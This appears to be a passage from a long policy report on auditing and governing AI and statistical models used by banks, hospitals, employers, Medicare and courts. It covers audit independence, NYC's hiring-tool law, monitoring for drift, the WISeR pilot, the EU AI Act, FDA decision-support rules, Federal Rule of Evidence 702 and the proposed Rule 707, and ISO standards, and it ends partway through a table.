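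The new guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. A credit committee therefore learns very little from a claim that a model complies with SR 26-2. The committee needs to know who validated the model, what they tested and what they found.

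SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks therefore have to choose their own controls for these systems, including AI agents that write credit reports and may give different answers to the same request. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

Most of the published reaction comes from firms that advise banks. Orrick calls the change a meaningful recalibration and reports industry complaints that examiners had applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model each year. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) links the revision to the agencies' policy of tailoring rules to each bank, and Davis Polk describes it as more principles-based. These firms' accounts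 are useful evidence of what changed, but not of whether banks will make fewer mistakes.

A fixed annual cycle can take as much effort for the brochure model as for the one behind $4 billion of loans, which is a good argument for flexibility. SR 26-2 still mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but its weaker treatment of independence is harder to defend, because outsiders can check a reporting line in minutes, while judging the rigour of a review takes an expert. A credit committee can keep the stricter rule and require validators to report to someone with no lending targets.

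### Who pays the auditor

How much a reader can rely on an audit report depends on who paid for it, what the auditors had access to and who could stop its publication.

| | Internal audit | Commissioned audit | Fully independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The organisation, through its own staff budget | The developer or user of the system, under a contract | A public auditor, regulator, research funder or news organisation |
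| What the auditor can see | Potentially everything, including code, data and staff | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law compels, or whatever the auditor can collect |
| Who sees the report | Managers and the board | The client, who may publish all or part of it | Usually the public |
| Main weakness | Auditors may fear for their jobs | Auditors may want more work from the client | Auditors may lack essential evidence |

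Reviewers with more access to a system are often less independent of the organization responsible for it. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model were independent of the company and had their own hospitals' records, but they had not been involved in developing the model. Deloitte worked for the Australian department whose welfare system it was reviewing, so it could examine the department's computer code, but the department controlled when the report became public.

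A buyer, such as a hospital, can reduce the conflict of interest in a commissioned audit by choosing the auditor itself, rather than leaving the choice to the supplier, and paying a fixed fee that does not depend on the result. The contract can require the supplier to give the auditor access and let the auditor send the full report directly to the hospital. Accreditation of the auditor's firm is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that the auditor asked the right questions in this audit.

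### An internal audit in five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, designed a process for auditing an AI product before release. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, they drew on practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance. An internal team auditing the deterioration alert could follow their five stages like this:

1. Scoping: the auditors examine the alert's purpose, whom it could harm and which principles the company has promised to follow. They might record that missing a sick patient is worse than wasting a nurse's visit.
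2. Mapping: they identify everyone who builds, uses or is affected by the alert, interview some of them, and begin a list of possible failures. A nurse might reveal that staff on one ward write observations on paper and enter them at the end of the shift.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that developers should have produced, including the model card and datasheet, and note anything missing.
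4. Testing: they try to make the product fail, using what they learned from the interviews. They could feed the alert observations that arrive four hours late and count how many deteriorating patients it misses.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the expectations from the first stage, write a plan to reduce the risks, and keep the evidence in a file that later auditors can follow.

Managers then decide whether to release the alert, delay it or drop it. The order of the stages is useful because the auditors write down what harm would be unacceptable before they see any results. The interviews also come before the tests, so the auditors can look for problems that no standard dataset contains.

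Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests and perhaps its blind spots. They proposed internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, which usually starts only after a product is in use. A hospital buying the alert would not normally see the internal report, but it could ask for the list of possible failures and what the supplier did about each.

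### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make outside audits compulsory with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor normally commissions and pays for the audit.

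The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and a tool selects 300 of the women and 400 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

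The ratio cannot show whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men who apply would be good at the job. Two tools and a lottery could then produce these results:

| | Tool A | Tool B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |
| Men selected | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
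| Selected people who would do the job well | 560 of 700 (80%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |

Tool A is good at finding capable people and Tool B is useless, but an audit would give them the same ratio. The lottery also predicts nothing, and its ratio is perfect. To tell the tools apart, an employer would need to compare each tool's scores with how well people later performed, preferably including some people the tool scored poorly.

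New York's law sets no pass mark for the ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. US federal guidelines from 1978 included a rule of thumb that treated the same kind of ratio as evidence of adverse impact if it fell below four-fifths, or 0.8. The employer was then expected to show that its selection method was related to the job. New York's law has no such second step.

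The number of applicants also matters. With only 100 women and 100 men, a gap as large as 30% versus 40% in selection rates would occur by chance about one time in seven, even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the 373 employers without a published audit may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide this themselves and do not have to publish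 their decision, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed. Vendors often had the software while employers had the applicant records, and neither was always willing to share. The interviews also suggested that the law poorly defined which tools it covered and who counted as independent.

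In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city agency responsible had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time. Staff on the city's helpline failed to direct 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the right agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

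Relying on complaints was always likely to produce few cases, because rejected applicants seldom know what software the employer used or how much it counted. A stronger law would require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and to explain any exemption it claims. It would also require evidence that the tool predicts job performance. These changes would cost employers more, but an employer that can't produce such evidence has little reason to use the tool.

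### Monitoring after adoption

Drift is a change over time that makes a model less accurate or its earlier test results less relevant. It can happen when a hospital admits older patients, buys a new blood analyser or starts treating an illness differently. EuroSCORE's overestimates built up over years, but drift can also happen within weeks. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 because changes in its patients during the COVID-19 pandemic had caused spurious alerts.

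Drift shows up fastest in measures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the number of patients flagged. If the deterioration alert covers 1,000 patients a month and works as it did in the silent run, it will flag about 114 of them. That number will vary by chance, usually between about 94 and 134. If the alert flags 160, someone should investigate at once, starting with missing data, software updates and changes in the patients.

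The hospital also needs to track the patients the alert misses, but monthly figures are unreliable. About 20 of the 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% should catch 16. If the hospital investigates whenever the alert catches 12 or fewer, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, or roughly once every two and a half years, even though sensitivity is still 80%. But if the true sensitivity falls to 60%, the rule has only a 58% chance of detecting the problem in a given month.

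Quarterly figures work better because they contain about 60 cases. If the hospital investigates when the alert catches 41 or fewer, the rule will give a false alarm in about 2% of quarters and have about a 93% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 60%. Quarterly figures take longer to arrive, so the hospital might use monthly alert counts as an early warning and quarterly sensitivity for more serious decisions.

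These rules belong in writing before the alert goes live, along with the name of the person who can switch it off. They might look like this:

| What staff observe | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 94 or more than 134 alerts in a month | Check the data and recent changes within two working days |
| 41 or fewer cases caught out of about 60 in a quarter | Have an independent validator review the alert within two weeks |
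| The supplier changes the model without notice | Switch off the new version until the hospital has tested it |
| The alert receives no data from a ward, or the wrong patients' data | Switch it off there immediately |

Switching off a model is safe only if something can take its place. The ward can rely on its four-hourly rounds if it still does them. If the hospital has cut the rounds and reassigned the nurses, it may have to keep using a faulty alert because it has no other way of finding sick patients. Staff should therefore occasionally practise working without the alert.

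The hospital's log of overrides is another source of evidence, especially if staff also record the reason for each override and what happened later. A low override rate could mean that the model is usually right or that staff no longer question it. To find out which, the hospital can have a clinician judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output, then compare the clinician's answers with the model's.

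### Records from Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how a monitoring system's design can leave important errors undetected. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, started the pilot on 1 January 2026. In each of six states, a private company uses AI and clinicians to decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. A doctor can request approval beforehand or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

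CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it does not meet the coverage rules before the company refuses it on those grounds. The company should normally decide within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient, and must explain a refusal in detail. The guide lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved can become exempt from review for a year or more.

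The payments work against some of these safeguards. Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they prevent. CMS sets that share at 25% of the treatment's average regional cost, before adjustments. If that cost is $2,000, a refusal could earn the company up to $500.

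The company earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if an appeal succeeds. This discourages refusals that doctors are likely to challenge, but has much less effect when doctors are too busy to try again, because the company then keeps the payment even if the refusal was wrong.

CMS argues that the companies have an incentive to reach the right decision the first time. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the agency will monitor refusals and can reduce a company's payments or remove it from the pilot if it finds deficiencies. However, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing CMS. According to the records, poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company could make up for a 10%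 cut by refusing about 11% more requests, if those refusals were not overturned.

The records also show that one system went live before it was ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. CMS kept the start date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was complete. EFF reports that some features were still unfinished or untested in April. Automatic approval was a sensible fallback for patients because it avoided refusals by an untested system, but it also meant that Medicare would pay for any wasteful treatment the pilot should have stopped.

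CMS's monitoring found problems. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon in New Jersey that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS also threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed its deadlines for fixing problems with its online portal.

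The letter to Virtix Health, the company for Washington State, went further, questioning its pattern of refusals as well as its blank or incomplete letters. During the first three months, Virtix refused more requests than it approved. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS required the company to submit a plan to correct its failure to meet the 72-hour limit.

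Lateness is much easier to monitor than accuracy, because a clerk can count late letters, while judging whether a refusal was wrong takes a clinician. Hospitals in Washington told their trade association that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria, according to Senator Cantwell's office. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, so their view is not independent either. A high refusal rate alone does not show whether the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose treatments it considered prone to waste.

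Reversals are a poor measure of accuracy too. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 requests, doctors resubmit 200 and the company then approves 160. If the second decisions are all correct, at least 160 of the patients (16%) qualified for treatment. But nobody has rechecked the other 800, so the true figure could be as high as 96%. Some of the 160 may also have been approved only because the doctor added a document missing from the first request.

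The override records from Texas suggest that clinicians did not simply follow the AI. But CMS requires clinical review only before a refusal, so the records cannot show how often the AI approved a treatment it should have refused. EFF had also asked for any tests of the systems' accuracy and bias, and said in September that important questions about how the systems worked remained unanswered.

Early results on treatment use don't fill these gaps. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study that compared the six pilot states with others over the pilot's first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted treatments fell by about 20%, with no significant change in the use of treatments outside the pilot. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to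 an immediate drop in use* notes that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without. Use would fall whether the companies were stopping wasteful treatment, refusing necessary treatment or discouraging doctors from requesting authorization.

Clinicians whose pay does not depend on refusals could re-examine 400 refusals and 400 approvals, chosen at random from one company, without knowing what the AI or the company's staff had decided. This would directly estimate the error rate in each group to within about five percentage points. At 15 minutes a case, the review would take 200 hours of clinicians' time, which is little for a programme in which two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months.

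## What laws and technical standards require

Laws make some of the checks described so far compulsory, but most happen only if a buyer, commissioner or auditor asks for them. The four sets of rules below cover much of what hospitals, government departments, lenders and courts will encounter in Europe and the United States. They do not include the bank regulators' non-binding SR 26-2 or New York City's hiring law.

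| Rules | Who must comply | What they must show | To whom | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply high-risk AI, and organisations that use it | Suitable data, documents, human oversight and accuracy | Usually themselves, then a national authority on request | Fines, or removal of the product from the market |
| US medical device law | Developers of clinical software, unless it is exempt | That the software is safe and effective, or equivalent to a device already on sale | The FDA | Warning letters, recalls or court action |
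| White House memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Testing, an impact assessment and five other practices | Their own chief AI officer and the White House budget office | The agency must stop using the system |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 702 | A party that calls an expert witness in a US federal court | That the expert's method is reliable and fits the case | The judge | The jury doesn't hear the evidence |

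None of these laws and standards sets a general pass mark, such as 80% sensitivity, so a hospital cannot tell from a supplier's claim that a ward alert is "legally compliant" how many deteriorating patients the alert misses.

### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that warns when a patient is deteriorating would normally qualify as a medical device of this kind.

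The Act also lists high-risk uses for stand-alone systems in eight areas, from education to border control. Several concern the decision-makers in this report:

- Lending: scoring a person's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud. A model that scores only companies is not on the list.
- Welfare: judging who is eligible for public benefits, or whether to reduce, stop or reclaim them. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have qualified.
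- Courts: helping a judge to research facts and law, or to apply the law to a case.
- Hospitals: deciding which emergency patients to treat first.
- Employment: filtering job applications or evaluating candidates.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts a court's incoming documents by type might qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour, so a credit-scoring system could not qualify. The supplier decides whether the exemption applies and must keep a written assessment for the authorities, so a buyer who hears that a product is "not high-risk" should ask to read the assessment.

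### What the provider has to show

The Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the provider. Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system needs:

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the ward alert |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from likely misuse, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Consider that nurses may neglect patients who have no alert |
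| 10: data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Compare the patients in the training data with those on the wards where hospitals will use it |
| 11: documentation | Write a technical file before the sale and keep it up to date | Explain how staff defined and counted deterioration |
| 12: logs | Make the system record events automatically | Store each score with its time |
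| 13: instructions | Tell users the purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Give the sensitivity for patients over 80 |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Let the hospital switch the alert off on one ward |
| 15: accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions | State the sensitivity, the threshold and the unit of counting |

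What counts as "appropriate" under the Act depends on the system's intended purpose and the current state of the art, but the Act gives no figures. A provider could decide that a sensitivity of 60% is appropriate for an alert that only prompts a visit, and an authority that disagreed would have to explain why. The provider also defines the intended purpose. If the instructions describe an aid to "clinical decision-making", the tests may have little to do with the hospital's plan to send a nurse within 15 minutes.

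The provider of most stand-alone systems can assess its own system before selling it, without an outside check. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements. The mark on a credit-scoring system therefore usually means that the provider considers the system compliant. Medical devices get more scrutiny, because the outside body that assesses the device also checks whether it meets the AI requirements.

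Authorities can obtain the technical file on request, but buyers have no general right to see it. Buyers are entitled to the instructions, which should contain the accuracy figures but not the data behind them. The contract terms for local tests and access to results are as useful under the Act as they would be without it.

Providers and users who break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. Giving an authority misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Authorities can also make a provider correct a system or take it off the market.

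### What the user of the system has to do

A hospital, bank or council that uses a high-risk system is a deployer. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough. It must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, which rules out a nurse who needs a manager's permission to ignore an alert.

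A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. Public bodies, and companies that score people for credit or for life and health insurance, must usually also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. In this assessment, they name the groups the system could harm and describe what they will do if harm occurs.

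Changing how a system is used can turn the user into a provider. If the instructions said an alert should only prompt staff to look at the patient, but the hospital began treating every patient who triggered one, it might have substantially modified the system. If so, the hospital would have to meet the provider's duties, including the technical file and the tests. The advice to repeat the assessment when the use changes therefore has legal force.

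Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a listed stand-alone system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that they consider harmful. The deployer must clearly explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. For a refused loan, "our algorithm declined your application" would hardly be enough. A better answer would be "the score decided the outcome, and two missed payments last year lowered it most". The applicant could then challenge the record if one of those payments had been made on time.

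The right does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as the ward alert. The applicant also does not learn how often the model wrongly rejects people, so a bank could explain every refusal clearly while using a model that predicts defaults no better than chance.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. A credit score now falls under the 2027 date and the ward alert under the 2028 date.

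The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A European harmonised standard turns a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into procedures that an engineer can follow. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In its proposal for the delay, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission also blamed missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

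The postponement was reasonable for companies that would otherwise have had to guess what an authority would accept. People who apply for loans, jobs or benefits in the meantime have less protection, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

The exemption for older systems is harder to defend. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A credit model that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while a similar one that went on sale in January 2028 would have to meet every requirement in the table. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then change little, even though credit models need updating as borrowers change. Systems intended for public authorities must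 comply by 2 August 2030.

The ward alert may also become subject to fewer duties than the Act originally imposed. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement of the final vote, the Commission can limit the Act's application where laws on products such as medical devices already contain similar AI requirements. Orrick adds that the Commission must request unified standards covering both sets of rules, so that companies don't have to follow two separate sets. This would save effort without weakening protection if the requirements are equivalent.

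### Software that US clinicians can check for themselves

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its developers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four conditions in the statute:

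1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

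The last condition matters most to a decision-maker. Suppose a program recommends halving a drug dose because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. If it shows the blood result, the test date and the relevant guideline, a pharmacist can repeat the reasoning and disagree with it. If another program combines 80 measurements and shows only "high risk", the pharmacist cannot review the basis for the rating.

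Publishing the program's code would not solve this, because few pharmacists could use it. The 2022 edition of the guidance recommended a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. It also recommended that the software flag missing or unusual patient information. A developer of a complex model could follow all of these recommendations, but a general account of how the model was built may not explain why it rated a particular patient at 70 rather than 40.

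The more urgent a decision is, the less time a professional has to check the software's recommendation, and the weaker the argument that the professional is the safeguard. A nurse whose patient may be dying cannot spend ten minutes reviewing a recommendation. This helps explain why the FDA treats alerts about patient deterioration as medical devices.

Before the 2026 edition, the agency wanted exempt software to offer a list of options rather than a single recommendation. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible where only one treatment is correct, since adding poor options would not help anyone, but a doctor who sees one answer has to think of the alternatives unaided.

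Software can be exempt without anyone having found it accurate. An easily reviewed recommendation can still be wrong, and an opaque model can fail the fourth condition even if it has done well in large trials. Exempting simple programs is reasonable because the FDA could not examine every electronic dosing table, but it works only if staff review the recommendations. Hospitals should therefore test any exempt software they install locally, especially now that the HTI-5 rule is ending the requirement for health record companies to display details of their predictive tools.

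The exclusion covers recommendations to health professionals, but the FDA's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and carers. The same statute separately excludes software for running a hospital, such as software that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need, so managers who rely on those forecasts also do so without an FDA check.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

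Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if an official approves every decision. By contrast, the FDA's draft credibility framework would usually rate the risk as lower when other evidence supports a model.

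Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions that resemble its real use and complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, possible harm and cost. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and a named official must accept the remaining risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public.

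Under the memorandum, an agency must test a system even if the vendor won't let it see the model or its data, for example by sending the system cases with known answers and examining the output. An office that buys a tool for ranking disability claims could run 500 old claims through it, including some that judges later decided on appeal. This would show how often the tool ranked a valid claim near the bottom, though not how the tool works.

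Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices for systems they were already using. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system. However, its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The agency must track its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary.

Outsiders have limited means of judging whether agencies comply. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, but they do not have to publish the test results or impact assessments, and the reviewer can be a colleague of the people who built or bought the system. A journalist or a member of Congress can pick a system from the inventory, ask for its impact assessment, and check whether the assessment is dated before the agency began using the system. The memorandum does not apply to national security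 systems or to state and local governments.

### Expert evidence and the output of machines

In US federal court, Rule 702 requires the party that calls an expert witness to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule also covers experts who use AI to reach their opinions, so a statistician who relies on a language model's analysis can expect questions about how the model was tested.

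A problem arises when a witness without expertise presents the output. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A witness who merely "pressed the button" presents facial recognition results without knowing how the system works. A lawyer could use such a witness to present what amounts to an expert opinion while avoiding the test that an expert would face.

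The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to the output itself. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's account, reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek comments on a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

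The committee rewrote the draft in response. The draft now applies to artificial intelligence rather than all machines, and requires the party offering a result as evidence to give its opponent reasonable notice. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

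An explanatory note to the draft suggests what judges should consider. Suppose a family sues a hospital and offers an AI system's report that a doctor missed a diagnosis, an example that Proskauer takes from the committee's own work. The judge could ask:

- whether the training data included enough patients like this one
- whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone could reproduce the result
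- whether evaluators independent of the developer had tested it, and whether the hospital's lawyers could
- whether the hospital had received enough information about how and why the system works

According to the note, the judge should usually exclude the evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The party offering the evidence could still have it admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and present studies that show few errors. This is a sound compromise, because a good explanation of one result is weak evidence of reliability if nobody has counted the system's mistakes.

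Even reliable output may be weak evidence. If the family offered a record showing that the ward alert had gone off, the hospital could reply that only 14% of patients with an alert deteriorated. The alert might pass every test in the draft rule because its error rates are well established, yet a jury that heard "the computer flagged her" could think it much stronger evidence than it is. The court would need to hear the 14% figure, the alert's positive predictive value, along with the alert itself. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

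On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comments on the revised draft. It wanted to hear from technical and legal experts in the autumn, and its report to its parent committee's June meeting recommended no action. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away.

The October 2026 symposium was meant to consider whether the drafts were needed and how to make them workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, also wanted to discuss whether an opponent can properly challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The meeting could not lead directly to a new rule, because the revised draft would first need another round of public comments. The project seems to have slowed since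 May. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

Another proposal, from Vanderbilt University law professor Jeffrey Bellin, would extend the restrictions on hearsay to statements by AI. Courts generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them (hearsay), but in the article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Some AI evidence would still be admissible under his proposal, as some hearsay is.

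The committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examining the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's proposal would give courts a familiar way to stop the police officer. For a score from a tested model, the draft rule seems better because it directs the judge to the training data and error rates.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, meaning fabricated recordings, images or documents made with AI. A party alleging a fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), 15 of 931 judges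 surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, a count that leaves out any fakes that went unchallenged.

Until the rules change, a judge can require basic evidence that a system produces accurate results, but the threshold is much lower than Rule 702's. The committee's list has no legal force, but judges can ask the same questions and lawyers can prepare answers to them.

### Certificates for managing AI

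Suppliers often answer questions about accuracy by showing a certificate. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the two main international standards bodies. The standard describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to develop or operate AI. The organisation must set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, check its own performance and correct problems.

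An outside certifier examines the organisation's records and interviews its staff. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they plan their audits. A certificate is more credible if the certifier follows this standard, but the standard does not change what the certificate covers.

Suppose the company behind the ward alert sets a target of 30% sensitivity, measures 33% in testing, records the result and has a senior manager approve it. The certifier could find this process in good order. A competitor with the same certificate might have set a target of 75% and reached 80%. The certifier has confirmed that both companies follow a suitable routine, but has not measured how many patients either alert misses. It may not even have reviewed the file for the product the hospital wants to buy, since auditors examine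 a sample of a large company's work.

The certificate still has some value, because a company with a working management system is more likely to notice a fault, keep track of versions and answer a customer's complaint. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope, which might cover only one office or product line, and for the list of controls the company has adopted or left out. But a one-person analysis firm without a certificate may have better evidence for its model than a certified multinational.

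### Standards for measuring a model

Other standards describe how to test a model. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification published in 2022, covers models that sort cases into classes, such as patients who will or will not deteriorate. It explains how to calculate common performance measures, test whether a difference between two models could be due to chance, and avoid problems such as data leakage. A report that follows it should let another tester understand and repeat the measurement.

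This is much closer to what the hospital needs, but the specification sets no minimum performance. A supplier could follow it and still report a sensitivity of 33%. It also permits weak measures such as accuracy and the F1 score, so the buyer still has to specify which figures to report. The standards bodies later began work on a broader replacement that also covers models for predicting quantities, so a buyer should check which edition a report uses.

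Among related standards, the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, and ISO/IEC 25059 sets out the qualities an AI system may need, such as robustness. Meeting these standards cannot show that a one-off estimate, such as a minister's costing, is right.

A hospital could turn the difference between the two kinds of standard into a request:

> Please send your ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its scope, along with a test report for version 2.1 that follows ISO/IEC TS 4213. The report should include the number of true alerts, false alerts and missed patients at a score of 60, and the name of whoever counted them.

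### Unfinished standards in Europe and the United States

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the legal presumption that comes with a European harmonised standard. The European standards bodies are writing a separate set for the AI Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from Denmark's national standards body, listed their progress on 10 July 2026:

| Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
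|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved in the final vote, with publication expected that summer |
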